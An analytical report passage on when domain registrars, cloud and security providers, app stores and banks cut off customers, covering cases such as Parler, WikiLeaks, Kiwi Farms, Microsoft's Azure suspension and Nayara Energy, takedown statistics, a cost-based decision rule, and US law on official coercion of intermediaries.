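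ICANN can end the accreditation of a registrar that ignores these duties. In September 2026 it did this to an Estonian company trading as Trustname, after four formal breach notices in about three months, according to CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026). ICANN arranged to transfer the company's names to other registrars, so its honest customers could keep theirs.

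How well the rules work is less clear. *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, by the Dutch registry SIDN, reports that the share of abuse reports leading to successful action rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024. DNSRF, a research group that tracks abuse reports, found an average below 80%. Even a high rate doesn't prove that phishing has fallen, since a phisher can replace a name as easily as Anglin did. ICANN's community is now working on a rule that would make registrars check a customer's other names after finding abuse. *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, by ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, says an initial report is expected by February 2027.

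### Why content is slower

A registrar can recognize a fake bank login page by looking at it. The page has no lawful use, almost every country forbids it, and it may defraud more people each hour it stays online. A complaint about a political website may require the registrar to decide which country's law applies and whether the site has broken it. If the registrar wrongly suspends the name, it silences the whole site.

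ICANN could have tried to make registrars decide such questions. Since 2013 its contracts for new domain endings have required registrars to prohibit copyright infringement and any other activity "contrary to applicable law", with suspension as a possible consequence. But ICANN said it could not require suspensions over allegations of blasphemy, hate speech or political organising. Post asks why ICANN included the terms if it did not intend to enforce them.

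Trademark disputes fall between the two. Under an ICANN procedure, an arbitrator can cancel a name or transfer it to a trademark owner if someone registered it to exploit the mark. That question is narrow enough for a standard process, and arbitrators had decided more than 50,000 cases by 2013. The owner of the name gets a chance to reply before the decision, whereas a domain company can suspend a name for phishing without hearing from its owner first.

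Tucows wrote in 2017 that, for most other content, it preferred to wait for evidence of due process unless violence or crime was imminent. It had 24 million names on its platform and received many complaints about them every day. The Daily Stormer was an exception. The site had been publishing since 2013, but Google dropped it faster than the registrar in ICANN's example suspends a fake bank. Public outrage can evidently make a company act within hours, but few complaints attract that much attention.

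Acting quickly also does harm when the registrar is wrong. In 2025 the NetBeacon Institute, which works on DNS abuse, proposed a way for owners to challenge mistaken suspensions. ICANN's community chose two other topics for its first new rules: checks on a customer's other domain names, and limits on new customers' access to bulk registration tools.

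## Have cloud and hosting companies cut customers off?

Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft have all cut off customers under political or public pressure, often with little warning. Small websites lost everything the company supplied. Larger customers did better. Israel's defence ministry lost only some of its cloud services, and an Indian oil refiner got its email back within days. A host can hurt a website more than a registrar can, because it can turn off the server and lock the owner out of the data on it.

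### What a hosting contract allows

In June 2018 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, signed a contract with Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Parler later sued over the contract, and the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) quotes its main clauses. Parler had to ensure that its users' posts complied with Amazon's acceptable use policy, which barred illegal content as well as anything "otherwise objectionable" and any activity that might harm Amazon's reputation. The policy was about as broad as Mastercard's rule on brand damage.

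One clause in Amazon's contract with Parler let either side end the contract if the other committed a serious breach and failed to fix it within 30 days. Other clauses let Amazon suspend or end service "immediately upon notice" once it determined that Parler was in breach, so Parler would get the 30 days only if Amazon chose to wait. If a user posted a death threat in the morning, Amazon could decide by noon that Parler had broken the contract, send an email and switch the site off that afternoon.

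How much a sudden cut-off hurts depends on how the customer has prepared. A site with a recent copy of its data and ordinary software can restart on another company's machines fairly quickly, but a business that built its product around tools only one provider sells may have to rewrite much of it before it can restart.

### What a provider can see

The host of a public website can read it like anyone else, so Amazon could collect examples of Parler's posts without looking inside its servers. A private workload, such as a company's files or an AI training run, is much harder to judge. The provider knows who pays, which services the customer uses, how much storage and computing power the customer uses, and in which data centre, but it may have promised not to look at the data. Customers can also add their own encryption, as the Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told British MPs in the Business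 and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026).

Microsoft ran into this limit in 2025, when it investigated whether an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted phone calls on its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had not opened the customer's content and had instead searched its own business records, including financial statements and emails. These contained evidence that Israel's defense ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. But Smith acknowledged that The Guardian, which had reported the story, had sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

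Microsoft could therefore tell that a customer was storing data in a particular country, but it learned what the data were only from journalists. Proposed know-your-customer rules would require cloud providers to find out more about their customers, but identity checks alone would not have helped here because Microsoft already knew who the customer was.

### Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010

When WikiLeaks began releasing US diplomatic cables, attackers flooded its site with traffic, so it moved to Amazon's servers. Amazon removed WikiLeaks within days, on 1 December 2010. The office of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had asked Amazon to cut ties, according to reports cited in CRN's *Amazon*. Lieberman's office announced the removal, while Amazon declined to comment for more than a day.

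Amazon then denied that a government inquiry or the attacks had prompted its decision. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service and endangered innocent people (Los Angeles Times, *Amazon says it dumped WikiLeaks because it put innocent people in jeopardy*, 2010). James Ball, a journalist and WikiLeaks volunteer, called this "disingenuous". According to *Amazon Issues Statement on WikiLeaks* (2010), he pointed out that the site had published only 300 cables by then, all redacted by news organisations.

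Amazon's objections would have applied from the first day it hosted the cables, but it acted only after the senator's office contacted the company. Informal pressure is the most likely explanation, although Amazon explicitly denied it and nobody has produced a document that contradicts the denial.

The Mary Sue's *Amazon Stops Hosting WikiLeaks* reported that the site went back to its earlier Swedish host. WikiLeaks also lost its domain-name service provider that week, according to Softpedia (2010). Neither loss did as much lasting damage as the payment blockade, which WikiLeaks blamed when it suspended publishing the following year. Almost any server can host a collection of documents, but WikiLeaks had few other ways to take card donations.

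### Amazon and Parler, January 2021

Parler claimed 15 million accounts by January 2021, when supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Amazon told the court that it had received reports of posts encouraging violence on Parler and had repeatedly raised them with the company in the preceding weeks. Parler said that Amazon had seemed keen to expand their business together.

Google removed Parler's app from its store on 8 January, two days after the attack, and Apple did the same on 9 January. The same day, Amazon emailed Parler to say it would suspend the account at 11:59 pm on 10 January. It wrote that Parler had no effective process for complying with Amazon's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". No court or regulator had ordered the suspension. Parler went offline that night, so even people who already had the app could no longer use it.

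Parler sued on 11 January and asked Judge Barbara Rothstein to order Amazon to restore service, arguing that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix any breach. Rothstein rejected the argument on 21 January because the contract also allowed immediate suspension, and Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules. Parler had admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence". DataCell, by contrast, had won its case in Iceland because its acquirer broke a contract.

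Parler also alleged that Amazon had conspired to help Twitter, which carried similar posts but was not cut off. Judge Rothstein found no evidence of an agreement between the two companies, and Amazon did not yet host Twitter's feed, so it could not have taken it offline. Parler said it faced "extinction", but conceded that money could compensate it for much of the harm. Rothstein did not decide whether Parler would survive or resolve its underlying claims, but she held that the public interest did not favour making Amazon host violent content while the case continued.

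On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones page, which it kept online through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). It returned in mid-February with a smaller American host, and Apple readmitted its app in May after Parler tightened its moderation. The five weeks offline came when Parler had been growing fastest, so they probably hurt it more than they would have hurt an established site.

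### Cloudflare and 8chan

Cloudflare mostly protects websites that other companies host. It receives visitors' requests first, filters out hostile traffic and passes the rest to the site's own server. It mainly defends against *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attacks, in which an attacker uses many computers to flood a site with traffic until the site fails. If Cloudflare drops a controversial site, the site keeps running until somebody attacks it, which usually happens soon.

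In August 2019 a gunman killed shoppers at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, after apparently posting a statement on 8chan, a largely unmoderated forum. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince, announced that the company would cut the forum off at midnight that day. He conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law, but called it "lawless" and linked it to two earlier attacks, in Christchurch and in Poway, California. He predicted that it would come back, as The Daily Stormer had. 8chan soon found another protection service, but lost it when the company leasing servers to that service withdrew. The forum returned in November as 8kun.

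Cloudflare later concluded that it should not have dropped either site. On 31 August 2022 Prince and Starzak, in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, compared cutting off security services to a fire department refusing to save the homes of immoral people. The company would still remove harmful material that it hosted itself. They also reported that after both cut-offs authoritarian governments tried far more often to get Cloudflare to drop human rights groups, often quoting the company's own justification. Cloudflare has an interest in making such requests sound dangerous, but one voluntary cut-off plausibly encourages requests for more.

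### Kiwi Farms

Three days later Cloudflare made another exception, this time for Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment, often of transgender people. In early August 2022 someone on the forum had falsely reported a murder to get armed police sent to the home of Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian trans activist. On 22 August Sorrenti began a campaign to make Cloudflare and other companies drop the site.

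Cloudflare blocked the forum Kiwi Farms on 3 September 2022. In *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), it cited an "immediate threat to human life" and said that police were moving too slowly. It denied acting directly because of the campaign against the forum, but said that the forum's users had become more aggressive in response to the campaign. So even by Cloudflare's account, the campaign helped create the emergency that led to the block.

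Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) measured what happened next in *No Easy Way Out*, using a complete copy of the forum's public posts and estimates of its web traffic. The publicity helped the site at first, and visits doubled the day after Cloudflare's announcement. DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, took over the protection but dropped the site two days later. A third company stopped protecting it on 15 September. The forum was offline for about a week in September and again in late October, when several large networks that carry internet traffic refused to connect it.

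The forum then stabilised at about half its previous number of posts, active users and visits. About 87% of casual users left, as did half of the core members. Activity on its main rival did not change significantly, so a general decline in such forums is unlikely to explain the fall. Earlier cut-offs, including those by Visa, Mastercard and PayPal in 2016, had made no visible difference to the forum's activity.

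By the time Kiwi Farms recovered, the campaigners against it had mostly stopped posting, but its operator was still active. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) describes how he bought his own servers, spread them across countries and wrote a replacement for Cloudflare's filter. He says the large networks had stopped blocking him by January 2023. When a fault at Cloudflare disrupted X and ChatGPT in November 2025, Kiwi Farms stayed online. Few site owners have the skill or patience to do this, and few forums would need to, but the case shows how cutting off a customer can end its dependence on the supplier.

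Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates, held back because it was hard to replace. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke the certificates for the forum's Tor address, and gave the forum three days to find another issuer. Vu and colleagues report that Harica postponed the revocation the next day, after someone pointed out that only two organisations issued such certificates. Cloudflare was reluctant for a similar reason, since more than a fifth of the web used its services.

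### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's largest case began with press reports and protests by its employees. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that a first review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August The Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on 25 September it disabled some of the defence ministry's storage and AI services.

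Microsoft justified the suspension by saying that its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave officials a chance to show that their use had complied with the terms. Microsoft continued to sell the ministry software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked it to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli authorities.

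The cut-off probably did little to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, more than a month before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment, and where the recordings went is not publicly known.

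### Nayara Energy

The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy on 18 July 2025. Nayara, part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, ran about 8% of India's refining capacity. By 28 July Microsoft had cut Nayara off from its own email and company data. S&P Global quoted Nayara's complaint that Microsoft had relied on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Nayara had paid for the services through Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, and India had not adopted the EU's measures.

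Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore its services. Microsoft restored them just before the hearing, ThePrint reported, so no judge decided whether the suspension had been lawful. Microsoft said only that it was committed to its customers and was discussing "service continuity" with the EU, according to Hydrocarbon Processing (2025). It did not explain why it had thought the sanctions required a suspension, or what had changed by 30 July. Most likely, it cut Nayara off as a precaution and then found that the law restricted it less than it had assumed.

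### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing him services. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Africanews, 2025).

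Microsoft (2025) replied that it had never "ceased or suspended" its services to the court. It also referred to a process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but did not say who had disconnected him. In June, Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft had suspended the account and that the company said the decision was made in consultation with the court.

Milward went further in February 2026, telling the British MPs that ending the service had been "the ICC's decision", not Microsoft's. Microsoft later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises a story in The Register. Given the retraction, Microsoft probably disconnected Khan itself after talking to the court. Microsoft's original statement can still be literally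 true, because its customer was the court, which kept its services.

In June 2025 Microsoft said it had changed its policies since the suspension, according to Satariano and Smialek. In April it had promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, according to Fortune. That promise might not have helped Khan, since the US government had sanctioned one person and had not ordered Microsoft to suspend services on that scale.

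### Why large customers lost less

Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks and Parler entirely, and Cloudflare withdrew all its protection from 8chan and Kiwi Farms. The Israeli ministry lost only specified subscriptions, and the ICC lost only one user's account. Nayara lost services it needed every day, but Microsoft restored them within two days of Nayara going to court. Parler also went to court but stayed offline.

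The difference is partly practical. A small website is often a single product on a single account, so a provider that stops hosting it has nothing else to supply to that customer. A ministry holds many subscriptions, and the provider can disable a few of them. Large customers also bring in more money, and other large customers watch how a provider treats them. Milward told MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. Probably few of Amazon's corporate customers worried in 2021 that they would be treated like Parler, but European governments did worry about Khan's email.

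The evidence against the customers also differed. Anyone could read Parler's violent posts, and Parler did not dispute that they broke the rules. Microsoft had only business records and a newspaper's account of what the Israeli unit had stored, so it had good reason to hear from the customer before acting. None of these cases involved a small customer with a private workload or a large one with openly violent content, so we can't tell from them how much of the gentler treatment was due to size.

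## How often do intermediaries cut customers off, and at whose request?

Where companies publish figures, cut-offs at a government's request are rare. In 2025 Apple removed 2,045 apps because governments demanded it, about one for every thousand apps in its store. The registry for .uk suspends about one name in 11,000 a year at the request of the police and other public bodies. British banks close small-business accounts far more often, but they don't say how many of those closures officials requested. Few companies publish how often they refuse requests, so nobody can say how likely a request is to succeed.

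### App stores

Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It removed nearly all of them for fraud or because they were outdated, and about 1.2% because governments demanded it. Russia demanded 1,213 of these removals, followed by Vietnam (335), mainland China (196), South Korea (108) and India (54).

One government's change of policy can change these totals sharply. Apple removed seven apps at Russia's request in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026). The Russian news outlet iStories believes most of the 2025 removals were VPNs. China led the 2024 list with 1,307 removals, but Heise's *Apple's App Store transparency report* notes that 1,131 of those apps lacked the licence China requires for games. A high count may therefore reflect routine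 licensing more than political censorship.

Apple's American total for 2025 was 39, all of them ByteDance apps removed under the TikTok law. The total excludes ICEBlock, presumably because Apple cited its own guidelines when it removed the app. *Taken Down*, from the campaign group AppleCensorship, found the same gap for HKmap.live in 2019. Apple's figures therefore omit two of the best-known removals that followed informal pressure.

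Reported counts may also omit some formal demands. India announced bans on 220 apps in 2020, but Apple reported removing only 140 there. Some of the banned apps may never have been in Apple's Indian store, so the difference doesn't prove that Apple undercounted.

Apple used to publish its refusals as well. AppleCensorship added up Apple's tables for 2019 and 2020 and found that governments had named 1,437 apps in 283 requests. Apple removed 1,060 of the apps, or 74%, but it removed at least one app in response to 96% of the requests. Two countries accounted for most of the apps that Apple kept. The United Arab Emirates named 275 apps in a single request, which Apple refused, and Apple removed only two of the 81 apps that Vietnam named. Apple removed 98% of the apps named by all other countries combined. In 2020 it removed every app that governments named.

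Some of these requests cited a local law, and others cited a breach of Apple's guidelines. Apple removed 70% of the apps in the legal requests and all 191 apps in the guideline requests. The figures suggest that a government without a suitable law can get apps removed by citing the store's own rules, although many of the guideline requests concerned gambling apps that Apple may have been glad to remove.

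Readers can no longer calculate these rates from Apple's main tables. Apple's *Platform Policy Violation Takedown Requests Received*, which covers early 2021, defines separate counts for requests, rejections and removals. The tables in the 2025 report show removals but not rejections, and Apple's broader report on government requests for late 2024 has no category for app takedowns.

Google removed more than two million apps from its store in 2025, according to Surfshark's *Google and Apple removed over 2 million apps in 2025* (2026). Surfshark, a VPN company, attributes these removals to breaches of Google's terms and gives no figure for government demands. Meduza reports that Russia's internet regulator alone sent Google 801 demands that year, but not every demand leads to a removal. In spring 2025 the regulator targeted 212 VPNs and similar apps in Google's store. Only six were unavailable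 there afterwards, according to data from the monitoring group GreatFire in TechRadar's *Russia demands over 200 VPNs are removed from the Play Store*.

### Domain names

Nominet, the .uk registry, suspends names without requiring a court order when the police or another approved public body reports that criminals are using them. According to Nominet's *2024 Criminality Report* (2025), the registry suspended 913 names this way in the year to October 2024, out of more than 10 million .uk names. That was the lowest figure since it began counting in 2013.

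Six years earlier the figure had been 36 times as high. Nominet's *32,000 .UK domains suspended as law enforcement and industry keep .UK safe* reports 32,813 suspensions in the year to October 2018, though this was only about 0.27% of .uk names. The numbers were so high mainly because of complaints about counterfeit goods and other intellectual property infringements. The domain industry blogger Murphy (2019) reports in *Criminal .uk suspensions down this year* that these complaints led to 28,606 of the 28,937 suspensions in 2019. Suspensions then fell from 22,158 in 2020 to 3,434 in 2021, and Nominet's *Record low for number of .UK domains suspended by law enforcement* attributes the whole drop to fewer counterfeit cases. The annual count therefore depended mostly on how many complaints one group of businesses made.

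Nominet now acts more often on its own investigations than on requests from public bodies. In 2024 it investigated 8,820 reports of possible phishing, malware and scams from commercial data feeds and suspended 6,315 domain names, about seven times as many as it suspended on request.

Refusals are rarely counted, but Internetnews.me reports that Nominet suspended 3,889 domain names in the year to October 2015 and denied 16 requests, so it granted more than 99%. It later reversed five of the suspensions. The rate is this high partly because the police know what Nominet will accept and have little reason to send anything else.

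### Banks, card networks and cloud companies

Eight large British banks closed just under 142,000 of their 5.3 million small-business accounts in 2023, or 2.7%, according to City AM's *More than 140,000 small business accounts were 'debanked' last year*. The banks' trade association said the main causes were dormant accounts, customers who failed to supply information and concerns about financial crime, so many of these closures involved no outside pressure.

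The banks attributed at least 4,214 account closures, or about one in every 1,260 accounts, to "risk appetite", according to UK Parliament's *Small businesses are facing 'needlessly tougher' circumstances*. MPs heard that banks had refused or dropped lawful firms in defence, pawnbroking and amusement machines because of their trade. But the MPs found that many banks don't seem to track whether a customer's reputation influenced a closure, according to City AM's *City regulator should force lenders to be more transparent on SME 'debanking'*. The true number of closures due to reputation could therefore be well above or below 4,214.

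Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, collected data from 34 banks and payment firms in 2023 for *UK Payment Accounts*, after public concern that banks were closing accounts over customers' political views. The firms had recorded political or other opinions as a reason in four cases and four complaints. The FCA followed these up and concluded that opinion was not the primary reason in any of them. This is good evidence that banks rarely give politics as a reason, but because the firms supplied the reasons themselves, it is weaker evidence that politics rarely matters. A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Reports on Payment Account Access and Closures* says the FCA's 2024 follow-up found that firms used "reputational risk" to mean different things.

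Visa and Mastercard do not appear to publish how many merchants are on their termination lists, or how many investigations begin with a complaint from an official. Amazon and Microsoft do not appear to publish how many cloud customers they have cut off under pressure. No count of informal requests exists for any of these industries, and no one has to publish a record of an official's phone call to a company.

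### Why famous cases mislead

Without counts, people tend to judge how often companies give in to requests to cut customers off by the cases they have heard of, which are a biased sample. A cut-off gives the customer something to complain about and reporters something to cover. If the company quietly refuses, the customer may never learn of the request. But a company can also hide its compliance by citing its terms of service, and it may publicise a refusal in order to look principled.

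In this invented example, officials make 1,000 informal requests in a year. Companies comply with 400 and refuse 600, so the true compliance rate is 40%.

If the public learns of 10% of the compliant cases and 1% of the refusals, it knows of 40 cut-offs and six refusals, so the apparent compliance rate is 40 out of 46, or 87%. If companies hide their compliance better and advertise their refusals, the public might learn of 2% of the compliant cases and 5% of the refusals. That would be eight cut-offs and 30 refusals, for an apparent rate of 21%.

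The size of the error depends on the ratio between the two publicity rates. The true odds of compliance are 400 to 600, or 0.67. Multiplying them by the ratio of the publicity rates, 10% to 1%, gives apparent odds of 6.7, equivalent to the 87% compliance rate above. Collecting additional famous cases would not correct the estimate, because they would have the same bias.

Counts of requests and removals leave out some decisions. Google said it removed apps similar to ICEBlock without hearing from the Justice Department beforehand. Officials may also not ask a company if they expect it to refuse. And intermediaries turn many customers away before serving them. Apple rejected 2.1 million of the 9.1 million app submissions it reviewed in 2025, and Google (2026) reported that it had stopped more than 1.75 million apps from reaching its store. If a store rejects a politically awkward app at this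 stage, the app never appears in a count of removals.

### How rights holders got a permanent channel

Some complainants don't need publicity because they have a standing arrangement with the intermediary. Tusikov studied eight such agreements, which large internet and payment companies adopted between 2010 and 2013 to act against websites selling counterfeit goods. They covered advertising, domain names, online marketplaces, payments and search. The companies and governments involved called the agreements voluntary, but Tusikov calls that a "deliberate misnomer".

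Tusikov based this conclusion partly on 90 interviews with officials, companies and civil society groups in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Payment companies, for example, were reluctant to police websites for brand owners until the City of London Police threatened them with criminal money-laundering charges. They then worked with the police and the brand owners to cut off websites' income without a court order.

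The US government was the main architect of the arrangements, and British and European Commission officials also took part. It wanted to protect American companies that earn money from trademarks and copyright, which had been shaping its policy since the late 1970s. Tusikov argues that the government also had a security interest in the data that internet companies hold about their users. The internet companies took part partly because they were coerced and partly because they shared some of the brand owners' financial and reputational interests.

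Once an agreement was in place, brand owners could send complaints to companies that had already promised to act on them. Advertising companies refused to place adverts on sites on an industry blacklist. Google resisted interference with its search results but began to rank infringing sites lower. The marketplaces eBay and Taobao removed listings faster, though they did not know enough to tell every fake from a genuine product.

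Other complainants had no comparable channel. Clara Sorrenti had to run a public campaign against Kiwi Farms, and Visa and Mastercard cut off Pornhub only after a newspaper column. The .uk figures suggest that a permanent channel helps complainants a great deal. In 2019, 99% of all .uk suspensions followed complaints that intellectual property owners took to a specialist police unit, which passed them to Nominet.

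That channel is now widening, but only for public bodies. *The Tax Man to get domain takedown powers* (Murphy, 2026) reports that fourteen enforcement agencies could make requests to Nominet in 2024 and that the tax authority is due to join them. Nominet gives the agencies the benefit of the doubt and usually gives the domain's owner 48 hours' notice. An act with provisions on domain suspensions also became law in April 2026, according to Nominet's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026).

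Tusikov's study explains how officials obtained agreements, but it can't show how often they succeed, because it covers eight agreements that companies accepted. Any that companies avoided would be much harder to find.

### Who tends to succeed

The table compares the main cases from the earlier sections. "Legal force" means the intermediary had a legal duty to cut the customer off. The customer sizes are rough judgments.

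| Case | Who asked | Legal force | Customer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, hosting, 2010 | Senate committee chair's office | None | Small | Amazon removed it within days; it moved to another host |
| WikiLeaks, payments, 2010 | No known request; US officials condemned it | None | Small | Lost card donations; suspended publishing for a time |
| Rojadirecta, 2011 | US government | Seizure under forfeiture law | Small | Lost two names; stayed online under others |
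| Online payday lenders, 2013 | US Justice Department | Subpoenas, but no order to drop customers | Mostly small | 26 stopped lending |
| VPN apps in China, 2017 | Chinese government | Licensing rules | Mostly small | Apple removed 674 |
| The Daily Stormer, 2017 | No official; public outrage | None | Small | Lost at least ten names; stayed online |
| HKmap.live, 2019 | Chinese Communist Party newspaper | No law identified | Small | Apple removed it; its website stayed up |
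| Pornhub, 2020 | Columnist and campaigners | None | Large | Lost card payments; deleted most of its videos |
| Parler, 2021 | No known request; public outrage | None | Medium | Offline for about five weeks |
| Navalny's voting app, 2021 | Russian officials | Extremism ban and threats of prosecution | Small | Both stores removed it as voting began |
| Russian domain endings, 2022 | Ukraine's deputy prime minister | None | Large | ICANN refused |
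| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Campaigners | None | Small | Lost protection; activity fell by half |
| TikTok, 2025 | US Congress | Statute | Large | Out of the app stores for under four weeks |
| ICC prosecutor's email, 2025 | US president | Sanctions | One user at a large customer | Lost his account; the court kept its services |
| DeepSeek in Germany, 2025 | Berlin data protection commissioner | Formal report, but no order | Large | Neither store announced a removal |
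| Steam, 2025 | Campaign group | None | Large | Removed some games and kept its payments |
| itch.io, 2025 | Campaign group | None | Small | Hid all adult games and kept most payments |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | European Union | Sanctions of disputed scope | Large | Lost its email; regained it within days |
| Israeli defence ministry, 2025 | Journalists and Microsoft employees | None | Large | Lost some cloud services |
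| ICEBlock, 2025 | US attorney general | None | Small | Apple removed it the same day |
| X and Grok, 2026 | Three US senators | None | Large | Both stayed; Grok's developer made changes |
| Autistici/Inventati, 2026 | US Treasury | Sanctions | Small | Lost its .org name and payments; closed |

Intermediaries cut off service in all seven cases where they had a legal duty to do so or plausibly believed they did. The customer's size didn't prevent these cut-offs, but it seems to have limited them. TikTok and Nayara soon got their services back, and the ICC lost one email account, while Autistici/Inventati closed.

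Customer size mattered more in the other 15 cases. Seven of the eight small customers lost the service, and the eighth, itch.io, kept it mainly by hiding its adult games first. Of the six large customers, Pornhub lost the whole service, the Israeli ministry lost part of its service, and the other four kept theirs.

As with app stores, officials without a law behind them did best against other intermediaries when they could hurt the company in some other way, as the Justice Department could hurt banks. But the officials who failed to get a customer cut off had all targeted large customers, so the table doesn't show whether they failed because they had too little leverage or because the customers were too powerful.

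Campaigners and journalists got at least part of what they wanted in every case in the table that involved them. This is weak evidence of their usual success rate, because the table consists of cases that became famous, and campaigns that banks ignore rarely become famous.

### A decision rule

The pattern fits a simple rule. An intermediary cuts a customer off when keeping the customer looks more expensive than dropping it:

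**expected penalty + reputational cost of keeping > lost revenue + legal and political cost of dropping**

The *expected penalty* is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. The punishment could be a fine, a lawsuit or retaliation by an official. The *reputational cost of keeping* is the business, staff and goodwill the intermediary would lose by being associated with the customer.

*Lost revenue* is what the customer would have paid over the rest of its stay, minus the cost of serving it. The *legal and political cost of dropping* includes a suit for breach of contract, anger from the customer's allies and lost trust among other customers. It also includes further demands to drop customers, which a cut-off can attract, as happened to Cloudflare after it dropped The Daily Stormer and 8chan.

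Suppose an official asks a cloud company to stop hosting a small website. In this invented example, the company sees a 5% chance that refusing will lead to an investigation costing $10 million, which is an expected cost of $500,000. It expects bad publicity to cost another $100,000, so the expected cost of keeping the site is $600,000.

The site would bring in $200,000 after costs. The company sees a 10% chance of a lawsuit costing $1 million, which adds $100,000, and expects to lose $50,000 of business from other worried customers. Dropping the site costs $350,000, so the company drops it.

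If the official is weaker and the chance of an investigation is only 0.5%, the cost of keeping the site falls to $150,000 and the company keeps it. The company also keeps it if the official is as powerful as before but the site is worth $2 million, because dropping it would then cost $2.15 million.

Under the rule, the truth of an accusation matters only if it changes one of the four costs, for example by making a penalty more likely. A law usually changes two of them at once, because it raises the expected penalty for keeping the customer and gives the company a defence if the customer sues. That may be why sanctions work so quickly.

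The rule is too simple in one respect, because an intermediary can also demand changes that make the customer less risky to keep, as Apple did with Grok.

It is also easy to make the rule fit any case afterwards, since companies rarely reveal these costs. Russia's demands for VPN removals are a somewhat better test, because the same regulator made similar demands of Apple and Google. Apple removed at least 98 VPN apps, while Google kept most of those it was asked to remove, according to Platforma's *Big Tech and Russian Wartime Censorship*.

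Apple and Google seem to have viewed the consequences of refusing differently. Apple said that disobeying Russian law could leave it "no longer be able to operate an App Store" there, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). Apple added that the US government had encouraged it to stay in Russia. Google's fine over VPNs in its store was trivial for the company. A Moscow court set it at about $298,000, according to Tom's Guide's *Google fined 22.8 million rubles for VPN distribution*.

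Russia may also have had less reason to punish Google, because Android users can install a VPN without Google's store. But Platforma found that both stores were still accessible in Russia, so Apple may have overestimated the danger. An intermediary acts on the penalty it expects, so an official whose threat looks credible may never have to carry it out.

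## What does the law allow officials to ask, and intermediaries to refuse?

In the United States, an official may urge a company to drop a customer but may not threaten the company in order to silence the customer. Customers often can't prove that a threat caused the cut-off, which weakens this protection. A company acting on its own may refuse almost anyone, although federal regulators have pressed banks since August 2025 to keep lawful customers.

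### Persuasion and coercion

The rule comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In the late 1950s a Rhode Island commission began sending book distributors letters listing titles it considered unfit for young people. It could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police visited afterwards to see what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, even though the commission had pressured the distributor rather than the publishers. The Court reasoned that the letters effectively banned books without requiring a judge to find them obscene.

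Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, tried a similar approach with card networks in 2015. He wanted to stop adverts for prostitution, including the prostitution of children, on the classified-advertising site Backpage. He had already lost a suit against Craigslist, a similar site, because federal law generally protects websites from liability for what users post. On 29 June he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery, asking them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards on sites like Backpage. The letter cited the federal money-laundering statute. Both networks dropped Backpage within two days.

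In November a federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop. Posner (2015), who wrote the opinion in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, accepted that Dart could denounce the site, even as sheriff, but held that he could not threaten card companies with prosecution to cut off payments to a site that also carried lawful adverts. This was so even though other agencies would have had to prosecute. Posner explained that Visa and Mastercard gave in to a county sheriff because they had little to lose by dropping Backpage, whose entire revenue in 2014 was $135 million, while theirs together was more than $22 billion.

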